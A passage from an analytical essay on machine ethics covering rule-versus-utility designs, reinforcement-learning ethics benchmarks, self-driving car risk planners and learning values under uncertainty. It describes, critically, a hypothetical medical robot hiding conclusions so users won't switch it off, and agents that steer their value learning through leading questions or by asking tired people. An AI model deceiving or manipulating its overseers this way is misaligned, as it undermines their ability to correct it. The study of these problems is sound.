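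By that point the agent is no longer utilitarian in the moral sense. Its function measures obedience as well as welfare, and could measure obedience alone. Any fixed way of behaving maximises some function over histories, such as one that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent behaves that way and 0 to the rest. Hibbard is right that utility functions can express rules, but this is a fact about the notation and doesn't support utilitarianism.

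### Must a rational agent rank everything?

Hibbard's argument applies only to an ethics that can compare every pair of histories. He thinks an agent needs to make these comparisons because otherwise it may be unable to choose between two actions.

Being unable to compare two options is different from finding them equally good. If the robot rates keeping its promise to Ann exactly as highly as reaching Ben sooner, one extra unit for Ben should make reaching him the better option. If it can't compare them, the extra unit may change nothing. Similarly, an extra £10 of salary rarely helps someone torn between two careers to choose.

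Writers on AI safety have often used money pumps to argue that capable machines will not have such gaps in their preferences. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* describes the classic case, in which someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. Gaps seem dangerous too, because an agent that has them might trade its way to a worse outcome, as Eckersley's machine could.

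In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) denies that any theorem shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, doesn't show that an agent violating its axioms will lose anything. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that, but Thornley points out that their conclusions depend on further assumptions that may be false.

With gaps, the doubtful assumption is that the agent ignores its past choices. It could instead refuse any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Suppose the robot gives up Ann's outing to take Ben to physiotherapy, and is then offered a shorter outing with Ann in place of the physiotherapy. Under this policy, it declines because the shorter outing is worse than the one it gave up. It has lost nothing and never had to decide whether physiotherapy is better than an outing.

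A critic in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems* calls the argument very weak and asks for a realistic example of a highly capable, useful system with incomplete preferences. Another objection is that the policy gradually fills in the gaps in the robot's preferences, since the robot now acts as if physiotherapy were better than the short outing. It does, but how the gaps are filled depends on the order of the offers, so the robot still has no fixed ranking. Thornley seems to have the stronger case, because an agent with gaps can choose sensibly and designers are free to build one.

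The essay *On Money-Pump Arguments* notes that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity and independence assume complete preferences, so doubts about completeness affect them too. It adds that some proposals for machines that accept being shut down rely on gaps in the machines' preferences.

Hibbard also has a stronger, practical argument. If people don't give a powerful AI their complete preferences, some other process will make the remaining choices. The robot could leave those choices to a nurse, but if Ben is on the floor and no nurse is available, the robot is still making a choice when it waits.

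Some logics for ethical machines leave some options unranked. *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*, by Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues, builds on a utilitarian logic by the philosopher John Horty that uses no probabilities. In Horty's logic, one choice beats another only if all its possible outcomes are at least as good as all the other's, and some are better. On the stairs, leaving Ann could give from −54 to 46, taking her down first could give from −4 to 26, and ignoring the alarm gives 0. No option beats another, so this logic permits all three. Baniasadi and colleagues add duty-based reasoning because they think either utilitarianism or duty-based ethics alone might recommend actions that people's values wouldn't justify.

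### Filtering and ranking

A designer can also keep the rules separate from the utility function. The robot removes every action that breaks a rule and then chooses the remaining action with the highest expected utility. *'Hard AI Crime'* describes a system that works in the opposite order, finding its best option and then checking it against the prohibitions that apply. The result is the same if the system moves on to the next best option whenever one is prohibited.

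With the rule about the stairs as a filter, the robot takes Ann down first, for 11 units. It does so even if Ben's heart has stopped, in which case he probably dies. Some philosophers accept rules that lapse when enough is at stake. If the rule lapses at 200 units, the robot will behave as it did with a penalty of 200 and leave Ann for the sake of the film. The designer can avoid this by counting only threats to life towards the 200.

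Filters also have to deal with risk. Engineers often use a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises expected reward while keeping an expected cost below a limit d. If stranding Ann has a cost of 1 and d is 0.001, the robot can take her downstairs despite the small chance that its battery will fail and strand her. But a maximiser will use up whatever the limit allows. If stranding her increases the reward, the best policy may be to strand her on purpose about one time in a thousand, chosen at random.

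A simple filter has no answer when every action breaks a rule, but a ranking of rules does. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, published in February 2026, score how well an agent satisfies each rule from 0 to 1 and take a weighted average. The lowest rule has a weight of 1. Each higher weight is

wᵢ₋₁ = (wᵢ + … + wₖ + 1) / β

where k is the number of rules and β is the smallest difference in scores that matters. If β is 0.01, two rules have weights of 200 and 1, and a third rule above them would have a weight of 20,200. An improvement of 0.01 on a higher rule therefore outweighs any possible improvement on all the rules below it.

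In one scenario, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A robot can pull a lever to divert it towards three other people, or push one bystander into its path. The table gives the scores under two rankings. One puts not personally harming anyone above minimising deaths, and the other reverses that order.

| Action | Deaths | Personal harm ranked first | Total deaths ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
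| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Both weights are finite. The method works because each rule's score has a maximum of 1, which limits how much a lower-ranked rule can contribute. If the rule about the stairs ranks above welfare, the robot takes Ann down even when Ben's heart has stopped. But it would accept up to a 0.5% chance of stranding her for the largest possible gain in welfare, since 200 × 0.005 = 1.

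The benchmark has 98 such scenarios, set in small grid worlds. Rosen and colleagues report results for 14 combinations of scenario and ranking. They trained agents with four versions of reinforcement learning:

- PPO, a standard method, used only the task reward, which was 100 points for reaching a goal, minus 1 per step and minus 100 if the robot came to harm.
- "Shaped" PPO subtracted a multiple of the moral cost from that reward.
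- CPO maximised reward while trying to keep the moral cost below a limit.
- PPO-Lagrangian also had a limit, and adjusted the size of the penalty during training.

Shaped PPO did best in all 14 cases, with scores from 0.786 to 0.996. CPO scored from 0.470 to 0.906. PPO-Lagrangian scored lower than an agent acting at random in 13 cases, and plain PPO did so in 12. So a finite penalty, which looked unreliable on the stairs, did better than formal constraints. The result is probably better evidence about what these methods can learn than about ethics, because experts had designed the shaped reward for problems they knew in advance.

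The scores can also mislead. With personal harm ranked first, letting five people die scores only 0.002 less than letting three die. In one scenario with such a ranking, the random agent scored 0.955 and CPO 0.849, perhaps because a robot moving at random rarely pushes anyone. During training, the agent receives only one penalty per episode for breaking a rule against a type of act. After pushing one person, it can push another without a further penalty under that rule, although any further deaths still count. Rosen and colleagues also acknowledge that a strict ranking can't represent two rules of equal force.

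When the ranking placed the robot's safety below that of humans, CPO and shaped PPO protected people and let the robot come to harm. Plain PPO protected the robot but was much worse at protecting people. This supports Grau's point that designers decide whether a robot will sacrifice itself, though here they had to train it to do so.

### Rules first or calculation first

The philosopher R. M. Hare proposed a two-level version of utilitarianism. In everyday life, people should follow simple rules that generally lead to good results. When they have the time and information to think critically, they should work out which act would be best. Designers who have adapted this idea to machines disagree about which level should come first.

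Bauer (2020), in *Expanding Nallur's Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes an agent that follows its rules first and uses a utility calculator only when they don't settle what to do and it has enough time and information. It then turns the answer into a new rule for future cases. In the stairs example, the robot would find the rule about Ann, take her down without calculating, and then go to Ben.

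But if the home also has a rule to answer every alarm immediately, the two rules conflict. Bauer wants the calculator to resolve such conflicts, and its totals would favour leaving Ann by 16 to 11. The original rule therefore protects her only until another rule conflicts with it. The agent might then store the exception and leave her on the stairs next time without recalculating.

Bauer defends this design against one by Don Howard and Ioan Muntean, whose agent learns virtues from examples of good conduct and gives rules only a minor role. He argues that virtues resemble rules, because each is a disposition to act in a certain way in certain conditions, so a machine with enough rules would have something like a character. His design also has the advantage that Ann's family could read its rules, which they couldn't do with dispositions stored in a neural network. But virtue also involves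 noticing when a situation is unusual, and a list of rules doesn't provide that skill. *Moral Challenges for Bauer's Project of a Two-level Utilitarian AMA* (2022) attributes problems in both agents to the complex relationship between human cognition and moral reasoning.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that people would lose confidence in rules if a calculator could settle conflicts between them. Bauer thinks the calculator could increase confidence because it would always give a definite answer. That might be true for the robot's programmers, but Ann needs to know that the robot won't leave her, and the calculator's answer may be that it should leave.

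Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, give calculation priority over rules. Their imagined medical robot, HedonMed, would look for an action that produces enough happiness rather than the best one, which economists call satisficing. If it expected to run out of time, it would follow simple rules while it continued calculating, then switch to the calculated answer. On the stairs, it might start taking Ann down and then abandon her a few steps later, when the calculation finished. This could lead to the same kind of fatal hesitation that Winfield's robot showed.

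The result also depends on what counts as enough. Lucas and Comstock define an adequate action as one that makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy. A strict reading excludes both ways of going to Ben, because Ann loses at least 4 units by waiting. Ignoring the alarm makes nobody happier, so it isn't adequate either. A looser standard, such as any gain of at least 10 units, would let HedonMed choose either to leave Ann or to take her down first.

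A robot that needs only a good enough result could use this freedom to choose the adequate action that breaks no rule, and so take Ann down at a loss of 5 units. But Lucas and Comstock don't use it this way. Violating a duty would not rule out an adequate action for HedonMed, and they conclude that such agents should have only the duty to produce the greatest good, which requires maximising rather than satisficing.

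Lucas and Comstock contrast HedonMed with EthEl, a robot that Michael and Susan Anderson designed to remind a patient to take her medicine. EthEl weighs the patient's autonomy against avoiding harm and doing good, and, as Lucas and Comstock understand it, never overrides a fully autonomous decision. HedonMed would override such a decision on rare occasions, when the patient's welfare required it. It would treat autonomy as valuable because people are happier when they feel in control.

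They also say HedonMed would have a decisive reason not to give an answer so shocking that its users would switch it off, and they present this as a safeguard. But an agent that hides its real conclusions until people are ready for them is deceiving its users for the greater good, which is what critics feared a maximiser would do.

### Keeping a commitment during a rescue

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compared several of these designs in a simulated search and rescue. A user tells a vehicle to save one particular person, but it may come across others who need help on the way. The vehicle can carry two people, and each of the five people in danger must be picked up within 45 units of time. The map is a 20-by-20 grid of cells with five 4-by-4 hazard zones, which the vehicle has a rule to avoid.

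They ran five agents on the same 1,000 random maps. The amoral agent only pursues its assignment. The utilitarian agent also makes detours to people within five cells if this raises its utility,

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

The deontic, utilitarian-deontic and dutiful agents all avoid hazards. The deontic agent makes no detours, the utilitarian-deontic agent makes detours, and the dutiful agent makes a detour only if it can still save the assigned person in time. In one version of the test, each step into a hazard took six units of time instead of one. In the other, it took no extra time.

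| Agent | Assigned person saved, hazards slow | Assigned person saved, hazards not slow |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 72.6% | 100% |
| Utilitarian | lowest of the five | 63.3% |
| Deontic | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | low | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | 81.2% | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent also saved the most people overall when hazards were slow. When hazards were faster, it saved an average of 1.54 people per map, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. The three agents with the hazard rule never broke it.

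This result is weak evidence against utilitarianism because the utilitarian agent was very short-sighted. It compared its current utility with its utility just after picking up the next person. That person added 50 points, and a five-step detour on clear ground subtracted only 5. The agent did not consider whether the assigned person would die later as a result, which would subtract 100. A utilitarian who knew the results would prefer the dutiful agent to the utilitarian-deontic one, because it saves more people. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that maximising immediate utility doesn't always give the best overall performance.

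The commitment may also not fully explain the difference between the two agents. The dutiful agent could make only one detour per mission. The utilitarian-deontic agent had no such limit, so it could fill both places in the vehicle before reaching the person it was supposed to save.

A dutiful robot with the rule about Ann would take her down the stairs, which fulfils its commitment, and then go to Ben. Without that rule, it could leave her on the stairs if it expected to get back in time to finish helping her down. It checks whether it can still complete the task, without considering Ann's fear while she waits.

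The second version of the test also showed that following a rule can prevent a rescue. Hazards in this version caused no delay or damage, but the deontic agent still avoided them and failed to save the assigned person on almost one map in five. The amoral agent drove straight through them and never failed. The utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart called this kind of obedience "rule worship". Avoiding hazards would protect the vehicle and its passengers in a real fire, but nothing in the simulation could hurt them.

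## Self-driving cars: minimising total harm, and whether people accept it

A self-driving car that overtakes a cyclist on a narrow road has to decide how much room to leave. Passing close endangers the cyclist, and moving out towards oncoming lorries endangers the passenger. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that makes this decision by estimating the risk to each person and combining the risks. The planner is only partly utilitarian, so one can remove the other parts and see what changes.

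### How the planner scores a trajectory

A trajectory is a path together with the car's speed at each point along it. The planner repeats four steps:

1. It generates many trajectories for the next few seconds and estimates the risk that each one poses to each road user.
2. It sorts them into four levels of validity. A trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level.
3. It calculates a cost for every trajectory in the highest level that isn't empty.
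4. It follows the cheapest one for a single time step, then plans again.

A person's risk at any moment is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to that person. The planner uses the highest value this reaches along the trajectory. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how much the collision changes the person's speed. If road users A and B collide, the change for A is

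Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by only 0.6. A curve fitted to American crash records converts this change into a probability of serious injury, which serves as the harm score. There is one curve for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists.

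The risk part of a trajectory's cost then has four terms:

- The average risk to everyone involved, which is the utilitarian term because the group is fixed.
- The average difference in risk between any two people, which favours equality.
- The greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is. An exponent of at least 1 shrinks this term because it ignores probabilities that are usually tiny.
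- A deduction for responsibility, Σ rᵢRᵢ, where Rᵢ is person i's risk and rᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how far that person is to blame for it.

Each of the first three terms has its own weight, and the deduction has the same weight as the average. The planner normally adds penalties for slow progress and discomfort, but drops them if every trajectory exceeds the risk limit.

A utilitarian has no direct reason to accept the deduction, because a pedestrian who runs into the road illegally suffers just as much from a broken leg as anyone else. Geisslinger and colleagues hope it will deter people who would step out because they know the car will stop, and a utilitarian could accept that reason if the deterrent worked. The formula as printed is also flawed, since it divides the first term, but not the deduction, by the number of people. With five people nearby, each person's risk has a weight of 0.2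 in the average. If the pedestrian's r is 0.3, his risk has a net weight of −0.1 in these two terms, so they would reward the car for endangering him. The team clearly doesn't intend this, and dividing both terms by the same number would prevent it.

### The cyclist and the passenger

Suppose hitting the cyclist would do 0.5 units of harm to the cyclist and none to the passenger, and hitting a lorry would do 0.5 units of harm to the passenger. The probabilities below are much higher than on a real road.

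| Trajectory | Risk to cyclist | Risk to passenger | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 1.8% × 0.5 = 0.009 | 0.04% × 0.5 = 0.0002 | 0.0092 | 0.0088 |
| Pass wide | 1% × 0.5 = 0.005 | 1% × 0.5 = 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0 |

Passing close gives a lower total risk, but passing wide spreads the risk more equally. The worst-case term doesn't affect the choice, because the greatest possible harm is 0.5 either way. Passing close lowers the average risk by 0.0004 but raises the difference in risk by 0.0088, so the planner passes close only if the average has more than 22 times the weight of the difference.

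Passing wide seems fairer, since the cyclist gains nothing from being overtaken. But over a million passes, it would cause about 800 additional serious injuries compared with passing close. If only equality mattered, a risk of 0.02 to each party would also be preferable to the close pass, even though it is worse for both.

The limit on acceptable risk can also make the car stay behind the cyclist instead of overtaking. In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) simulated a car behind a slow scooter on a road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the car overtook because its planner penalised slow driving. With a limit of 10⁻⁷, it stayed behind, although nobody had programmed a rule about overtaking.

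### Results in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others made deliberately dangerous. They gave the first three terms equal weight and left out responsibility. Compared with a selfish planner, which minimises only its own car's risk, their planner greatly reduced the highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists and left the car's own risk about the same. The actual harm to other road users from collisions was similar under both planners.

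Geisslinger's later simulations used weights of 0.53 for the average, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst case, taken from a survey. They also tested each term separately. The table gives the total harm from collisions in 2,000 scenarios.

| Planner | Car's occupants | Pedestrians and cyclists | Other road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (no risk terms) | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
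| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst case only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| All three | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |

Even the selfish planner caused only slightly more than half as much harm as the ordinary one, because avoiding a collision usually protects both sides. The utilitarian planner caused the least harm. It also caused less than half as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists as the selfish planner, without any special rule to protect them, because collisions hurt them most. Adding the other two terms reduced harm to them only slightly further and increased total harm.

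Compared with the utilitarian planner, the planner that used only equality reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by another 0.69 units but increased harm to the car's occupants by 5.42. The worst-case planner was almost as bad as the ordinary one, probably because it doesn't count a lower chance of serious injury as an improvement.

The small differences in this table could easily be due to chance, since they come from few collisions. The other road users also followed fixed paths and never braked for the car, so the simulation couldn't test the responsibility term and put slow-driving cars at a disadvantage.

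In these tests, the limit on how much risk the car would accept for the sake of speed affected total harm more than the choice between the selfish and combined planners, which share out risk differently. A limit of 10⁻⁵ reduced the combined planner's total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, a drop about ten times the gap between the two planners. Tightening the limit to 10⁻⁶ raised the harm to 12.73, perhaps because of the drivers who never brake.

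Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise the planner for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. They say it overlooks that one person may suffer more than another in the same collision. That seems mistaken, because the harm formula gives a cyclist and a driver different scores. But they are right that the planner ignores what other people know. A driver may not know that a self-driving car is overtaking in her blind spot, even if the car's sensors show her position clearly.

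Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner can minimise the car's risk (selfish), the risk to other road users as those users would estimate it (altruistic), or the average of the two. They ran it in 683 scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions. Compared with the selfish version, the version that minimised the average put 7.5% to 8.7% more risk on the car and 8.4% to 22.3% less on each other road user. The altruistic version produced the most risk overall because it exposed its own passengers to so much. A utilitarian would expect this, since harm to passengers counts too. But the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and their risk measure reflects how alarming a manoeuvre would seem as well as how likely it is to hurt anyone.

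### Ordinary driving and forced choices

Public debate about self-driving cars has mostly concerned forced choices, such as whether to hit one pedestrian or five. These are rare, and a real car can seldom predict the outcomes well enough to make such a choice. But it constantly adjusts its speed and its distance from other road users, and IEAI's *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, a summary from a Munich ethics institute, notes that these routine decisions determine who is exposed to more risk.

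Each decision has so little effect that Geisslinger could hardly see the difference between the selfish and combined planners in a single scenario, though the totals differed. Suppose ten million cars each pass ten cyclists a day, and leaving slightly less room raises the chance of a serious injury by one in 100 million per pass. No single pass would look like a moral dilemma, but together they would cause one more serious injury every day.

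Designers still can't ignore forced choices. If every trajectory is almost certain to hit someone, the planner will choose the one with the highest expected utility, as usual, and that choice will determine who is hit.

### Germany's rule on weighing victims

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) wrote twenty rules for these cars. One is close to utilitarian, since it allows the state to license automated cars only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers. Another, on unavoidable accidents, prohibits distinguishing between victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and offsetting victims against one another. But the commission added that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". The same rule forbids people who help to create the risks of traffic to sacrifice people who don't.

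A car that counted quality-adjusted life years would often spare a child rather than an old man, which this rule forbids. The rule also seems to forbid a car from swerving into one pedestrian on the pavement to save its five passengers, although a utilitarian would normally require the car to swerve.

It is hard to see how a car can reduce the number of injuries without offsetting victims against one another. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, addressed a similar conflict in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich. Germany's constitutional court had ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane, even if it is heading for a larger number of people. Lütge answers that the plane contains particular, identifiable people, whereas someone who programs a car in advance to reduce casualties doesn't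 know who the victims will be.

Minimising total harm works well if everyone is equally likely to be any of the people affected, like the observer in Harsanyi's thought experiment. If a crash must hit either one person or five, programming the car to hit the one reduces each person's chance of being hit from five in six to one in six. But sometimes the programmer knows in advance which group will lose. For example, someone who cycles everywhere and never travels by car gains nothing from a policy of passing cyclists closely.

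The ban on considering age can also hurt the old people it is meant to protect. They tend to suffer worse injuries in the same collision, so a planner that ignores age underestimates their risk. The commission's ban covers only unavoidable accidents, so a car could still give a frail pedestrian more room beforehand, but Geisslinger and colleagues leave age out altogether.

Germany's 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving turned some of the commission's recommendations into law. A car's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority and, if it can't avoid endangering someone's life, must not weigh people by personal characteristics. The Act doesn't explicitly prohibit counting victims. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles also ban weighing people by personal characteristics, and they forbid prioritising the lives of people inside the car over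 those of people outside, which appears to exclude the selfish planner.

### Whether people would buy one

Many people would want a car that puts its passengers first. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) report six online surveys of US residents. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, with 451 people, average approval of the sacrifice was only 23% when it would save a single pedestrian.

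The third survey asked 259 people to imagine that they were in the car with someone else, such as a family member. They still tended to rate the sacrifice as moral, but when they imagined dying with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car that would make this sacrifice was 19 on a scale up to 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among different algorithms. An algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a choice for other people's cars, but only 33 as a choice for their own.

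Most people also disliked the idea of a law requiring everyone to have the utilitarian car, though such a law would seem to solve this problem. Among 376 people in the fifth survey, average support for enforcing the sacrifice by law was below the midpoint in every scenario. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

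Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a law requiring self-driving cars to be utilitarian could delay the adoption of safer cars and so cause more deaths than it prevented. If self-driving cars would save 10,000 lives a year, and making them utilitarian would save 50 more each year, a one-month delay would lead to over 800 deaths. The utilitarian setting would take more than 16 years to save that many lives. A utilitarian government might therefore have to permit selfish cars.

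However, these surveys asked about a car that would certainly kill its passenger, and the choice between real planners is much less extreme. In Geisslinger's simulations, the utilitarian planner did about 4% more harm to its own occupants than the selfish one, but 24% less than the ordinary one. If those figures held on real roads, a dealer could truthfully tell buyers that they would be much safer in the utilitarian car than in an ordinary one. Bonnefon and colleagues didn't test how people would respond to that claim. They also warn that they surveyed people when the issue was only starting to reach the public, so opinion may have changed since.

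### Different standards for machines

People seem to expect machines to be more utilitarian than humans. In two online experiments from 2015, with 316 participants in total, people more strongly expected a robot than a human to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and blamed the robot more if it didn't. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found further evidence in three more studies. People blamed robots more for letting four people die than for killing one to save them, while the reverse was true for humans.

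But people can expect a machine to be utilitarian and still distrust it. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 people in total. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK read moral advice that supposedly came from either human experts or AI systems. They trusted the AI less, even when the advice was identical.

Participants' trust in utilitarian advisers depended on the dilemma. They trusted these advisers less when the victim's death was the means of saving others, as when someone smothers a crying baby so that soldiers won't find a group in hiding. They trusted them more when the death was a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas away from six people and towards one. But 70% of participants favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect dilemmas. After adjusting for whether participants agreed with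 the advice, Myers and Everett found that participants trusted utilitarian advisers less in both kinds of dilemma.

The second study, with 1,030 people, added dilemmas about impartial help, such as whether to spend a week building houses for strangers or looking after one's lonely mother. Only 22% preferred the utilitarian option. Participants also had less trust in advisers who recommended it, but this was because they disagreed with the advice. When the advice was to kill someone for the greater good, distrust remained after adjusting for disagreement, and it was stronger towards human advisers than towards AI. A machine may therefore lose less trust than a person by recommending such a sacrifice, though people trust it less to begin with. People may respond differently to a self-driving car, because a passenger can't ignore its decision once it has swerved, as they could ignore advice.

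### What approval shows

Public approval can't make a car's choice right. People call the utilitarian car moral but oppose requiring it by law, so if approval decided what was right, it would be hard to say which of these opinions should count.

Survey answers might still be evidence about what is right. People's moral judgments are probably better evidence than their plans to buy, since buyers have their own safety at stake. But people also rated the sacrifice as less moral when they imagined a family member in the car than when they imagined being alone. A utilitarian will call that bias, while a critic will say that people have special duties to their families, and asking more people wouldn't settle which of them is right.

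Geisslinger's weights also come from a survey with a narrow sample of 247 people, mostly German, male and in their twenties. On average they gave the worst-case principle a weight of 35%, but individual answers ranged over about 85 percentage points. They answered without knowing what each principle would do on the road. In the simulation, the worst-case principle on its own did almost twice as much harm as the utilitarian one, and people who knew that might have given it much less weight.

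## Learning the utility function and acting while unsure of it

Designers chose nearly all the numbers in the examples so far, and small changes to those numbers often reversed what the robot did. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe how this usually goes. The designer starts with a simple proxy, watches the agent find an easy way to score highly that nobody wanted, adds a correction, and tries again. Each correction deals only with a trick that someone has already seen. So many researchers now have the agent learn the function from people instead. They mostly use three kinds of evidence:

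- Reward signals: people rate what the robot does, and it learns to act in ways that earn good ratings. Developers train language models in much the same way.
- Behaviour: the robot watches people and works backwards to the reward function that would best explain what they do. This is inverse reinforcement learning, and it goes wrong when people act by mistake, as Ann did with her pills.
- Questions: the robot asks people what they want and interprets the answers.

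*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, finds it unsurprising that reinforcement learning attracts people who work on ethical machines, since it trains agents to make decisions. But a robot has to act while it is still learning what matters, and it has to decide when to stop and ask.

### Cake or death

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, treat the right utility function as one more fact that the robot can't see. They use a partially observable Markov decision process, which adds two things to the ordinary kind: a set of observations, and the probability of each observation given the robot's action and the state it leads to. The robot never sees the state itself, so it keeps a belief b(s), the probability that the true state is s. The expected value of a policy π is

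Σₛ b(s) × V^π(s)

where V^π(s) is the reward the policy would earn on average if the state were s. In their model, the state includes which utility function is correct. The robot finds this out as it would find out whether Ben has fallen, by gathering evidence.

Their first example comes from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, who took its name from an Eddie Izzard sketch. A robot assigns equal probability to two possibilities, that baking people cakes is right and that killing them is right. It can bake one cake, kill three people, or ask a companion who knows which is right.

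| Policy | Value if baking is right | Value if killing is right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is right | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Asking is best here because the robot loses no utility by doing so. Let p be the probability that killing is right and c the utility lost by asking. Asking then has an expected utility of 1 + 2p − c, baking 1 − p, and killing 3p, so the robot should ask if c is less than both 3p and 1 − p. At even odds, it should ask if c is below 0.5. If it is 90% sure that killing is right, the limit falls to 0.1, so a robot with c = 0.2 kills three people without asking.

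That result is so alarming partly because the example has no penalty for killing people wrongly. With a penalty of 100, the 90% sure robot would score −7.3 by killing and 0.1 by baking, and it would accept a deduction of up to 2.7 points to ask. So a robot's caution depends on both its doubts and the stakes the designer wrote into the candidate functions.

In Abel and colleagues' second example, a robot has to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. It doesn't know whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. The short route through a fire has a 70% chance of destroying the robot, the long route has a 5% chance of losing the object, and asking the owner lowers the robot's score by 0.5. Without a fire, the short route is best whatever the owner prefers, so the robot has no reason to ask. With a fire, Abel and colleagues conclude that it should ask first. Their printed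 values don't support this if the two preferences are equally likely, because the long route scores 5.7 and asking scores 5.6. But the 5.7 leaves out their penalty of 10 for losing the object. Including the penalty lowers the long route to 5.2 and asking to 5.35, so asking scores higher.

They see it as an advantage that their robot will not gather information when doing so would lose too much expected utility. For example, it would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are unethical. This is reassuring only if the robot already assigns a fairly high probability to the experiments being very bad.

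Nallur points out that the designer still has to supply the possible utility functions. The robot can learn which of them is best supported, but not that all of them are wrong. Abel and colleagues also leave open who should teach the robot. A single owner could teach it and take responsibility for it, or the robot could learn everyone's preferences and maximise some combination of them, which requires an aggregation rule.

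### Steering the answer

A robot that learns its values while operating already has some values, and these can affect what it is willing to learn. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this problem with the "cake or death" example.

Suppose the robot judges its future acts by its present values, which are split evenly between the two functions. If it asks and hears "cake", it will bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5. If it hears "death", it will kill three people, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is worth 1 on average, while killing three people without asking is worth 1.5, so this naive robot doesn't ask. The remedy is to judge each future act by the values the robot will have when it acts, which raises the value of asking to 2.

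A subtler problem remains if the robot can predict that its companion will say "cake". Asking would then lead to one cake and a score of 1, while keeping quiet would leave its values evenly split, so killing would still score 1.5. The robot therefore avoids asking because it knows what the answer will be. If cakes were the easier option, it would seek out that same answer. Armstrong lists methods such an agent could use, including choosing whom to ask, waiting until people are tired, and asking leading questions. A care robot that finds it easier to leave Ben in his chair than to walk him could wait until the end of a nurse's hardest shift to ask which it should do.

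Armstrong's solution is a condition that he calls "conservation of expected ethics". Let C(u) mean that u is the correct utility function. For every u and every action a,

E[P(C(u)) after a] = P(C(u)) now

The robot can still expect to learn. Its probability for "cake" may be about to jump from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but it must consider both jumps equally likely. If it knows that the answer will be "cake", it must already believe "cake", so it gains nothing by keeping quiet.

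This condition doesn't cover statements that mix values with facts. Suppose the robot can produce three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It expects to score 1.5, by making three of the easy thing at half value. Now someone reliable is about to say that the harder option is the right one, which would lower its expected score to 1. The news favours neither cake nor death, so the condition holds, but the robot would still rather not hear it. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact h, such as "cakes are easy":

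E[P(C(u) | h) after a] = P(C(u) | h) now

An agent that meets this stronger condition, and judges its future acts by its future values, has nothing to gain from steering what it learns. It asks questions only when the answers could improve its choices. Armstrong admitted he didn't know how to build such an agent and that the condition might be too strict to be useful. He also offered a cruder alternative, adapted from his earlier work on off switches, in which the agent receives compensation whenever people change its utility function, so that it neither resists nor seeks the change. However, this agent would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now.

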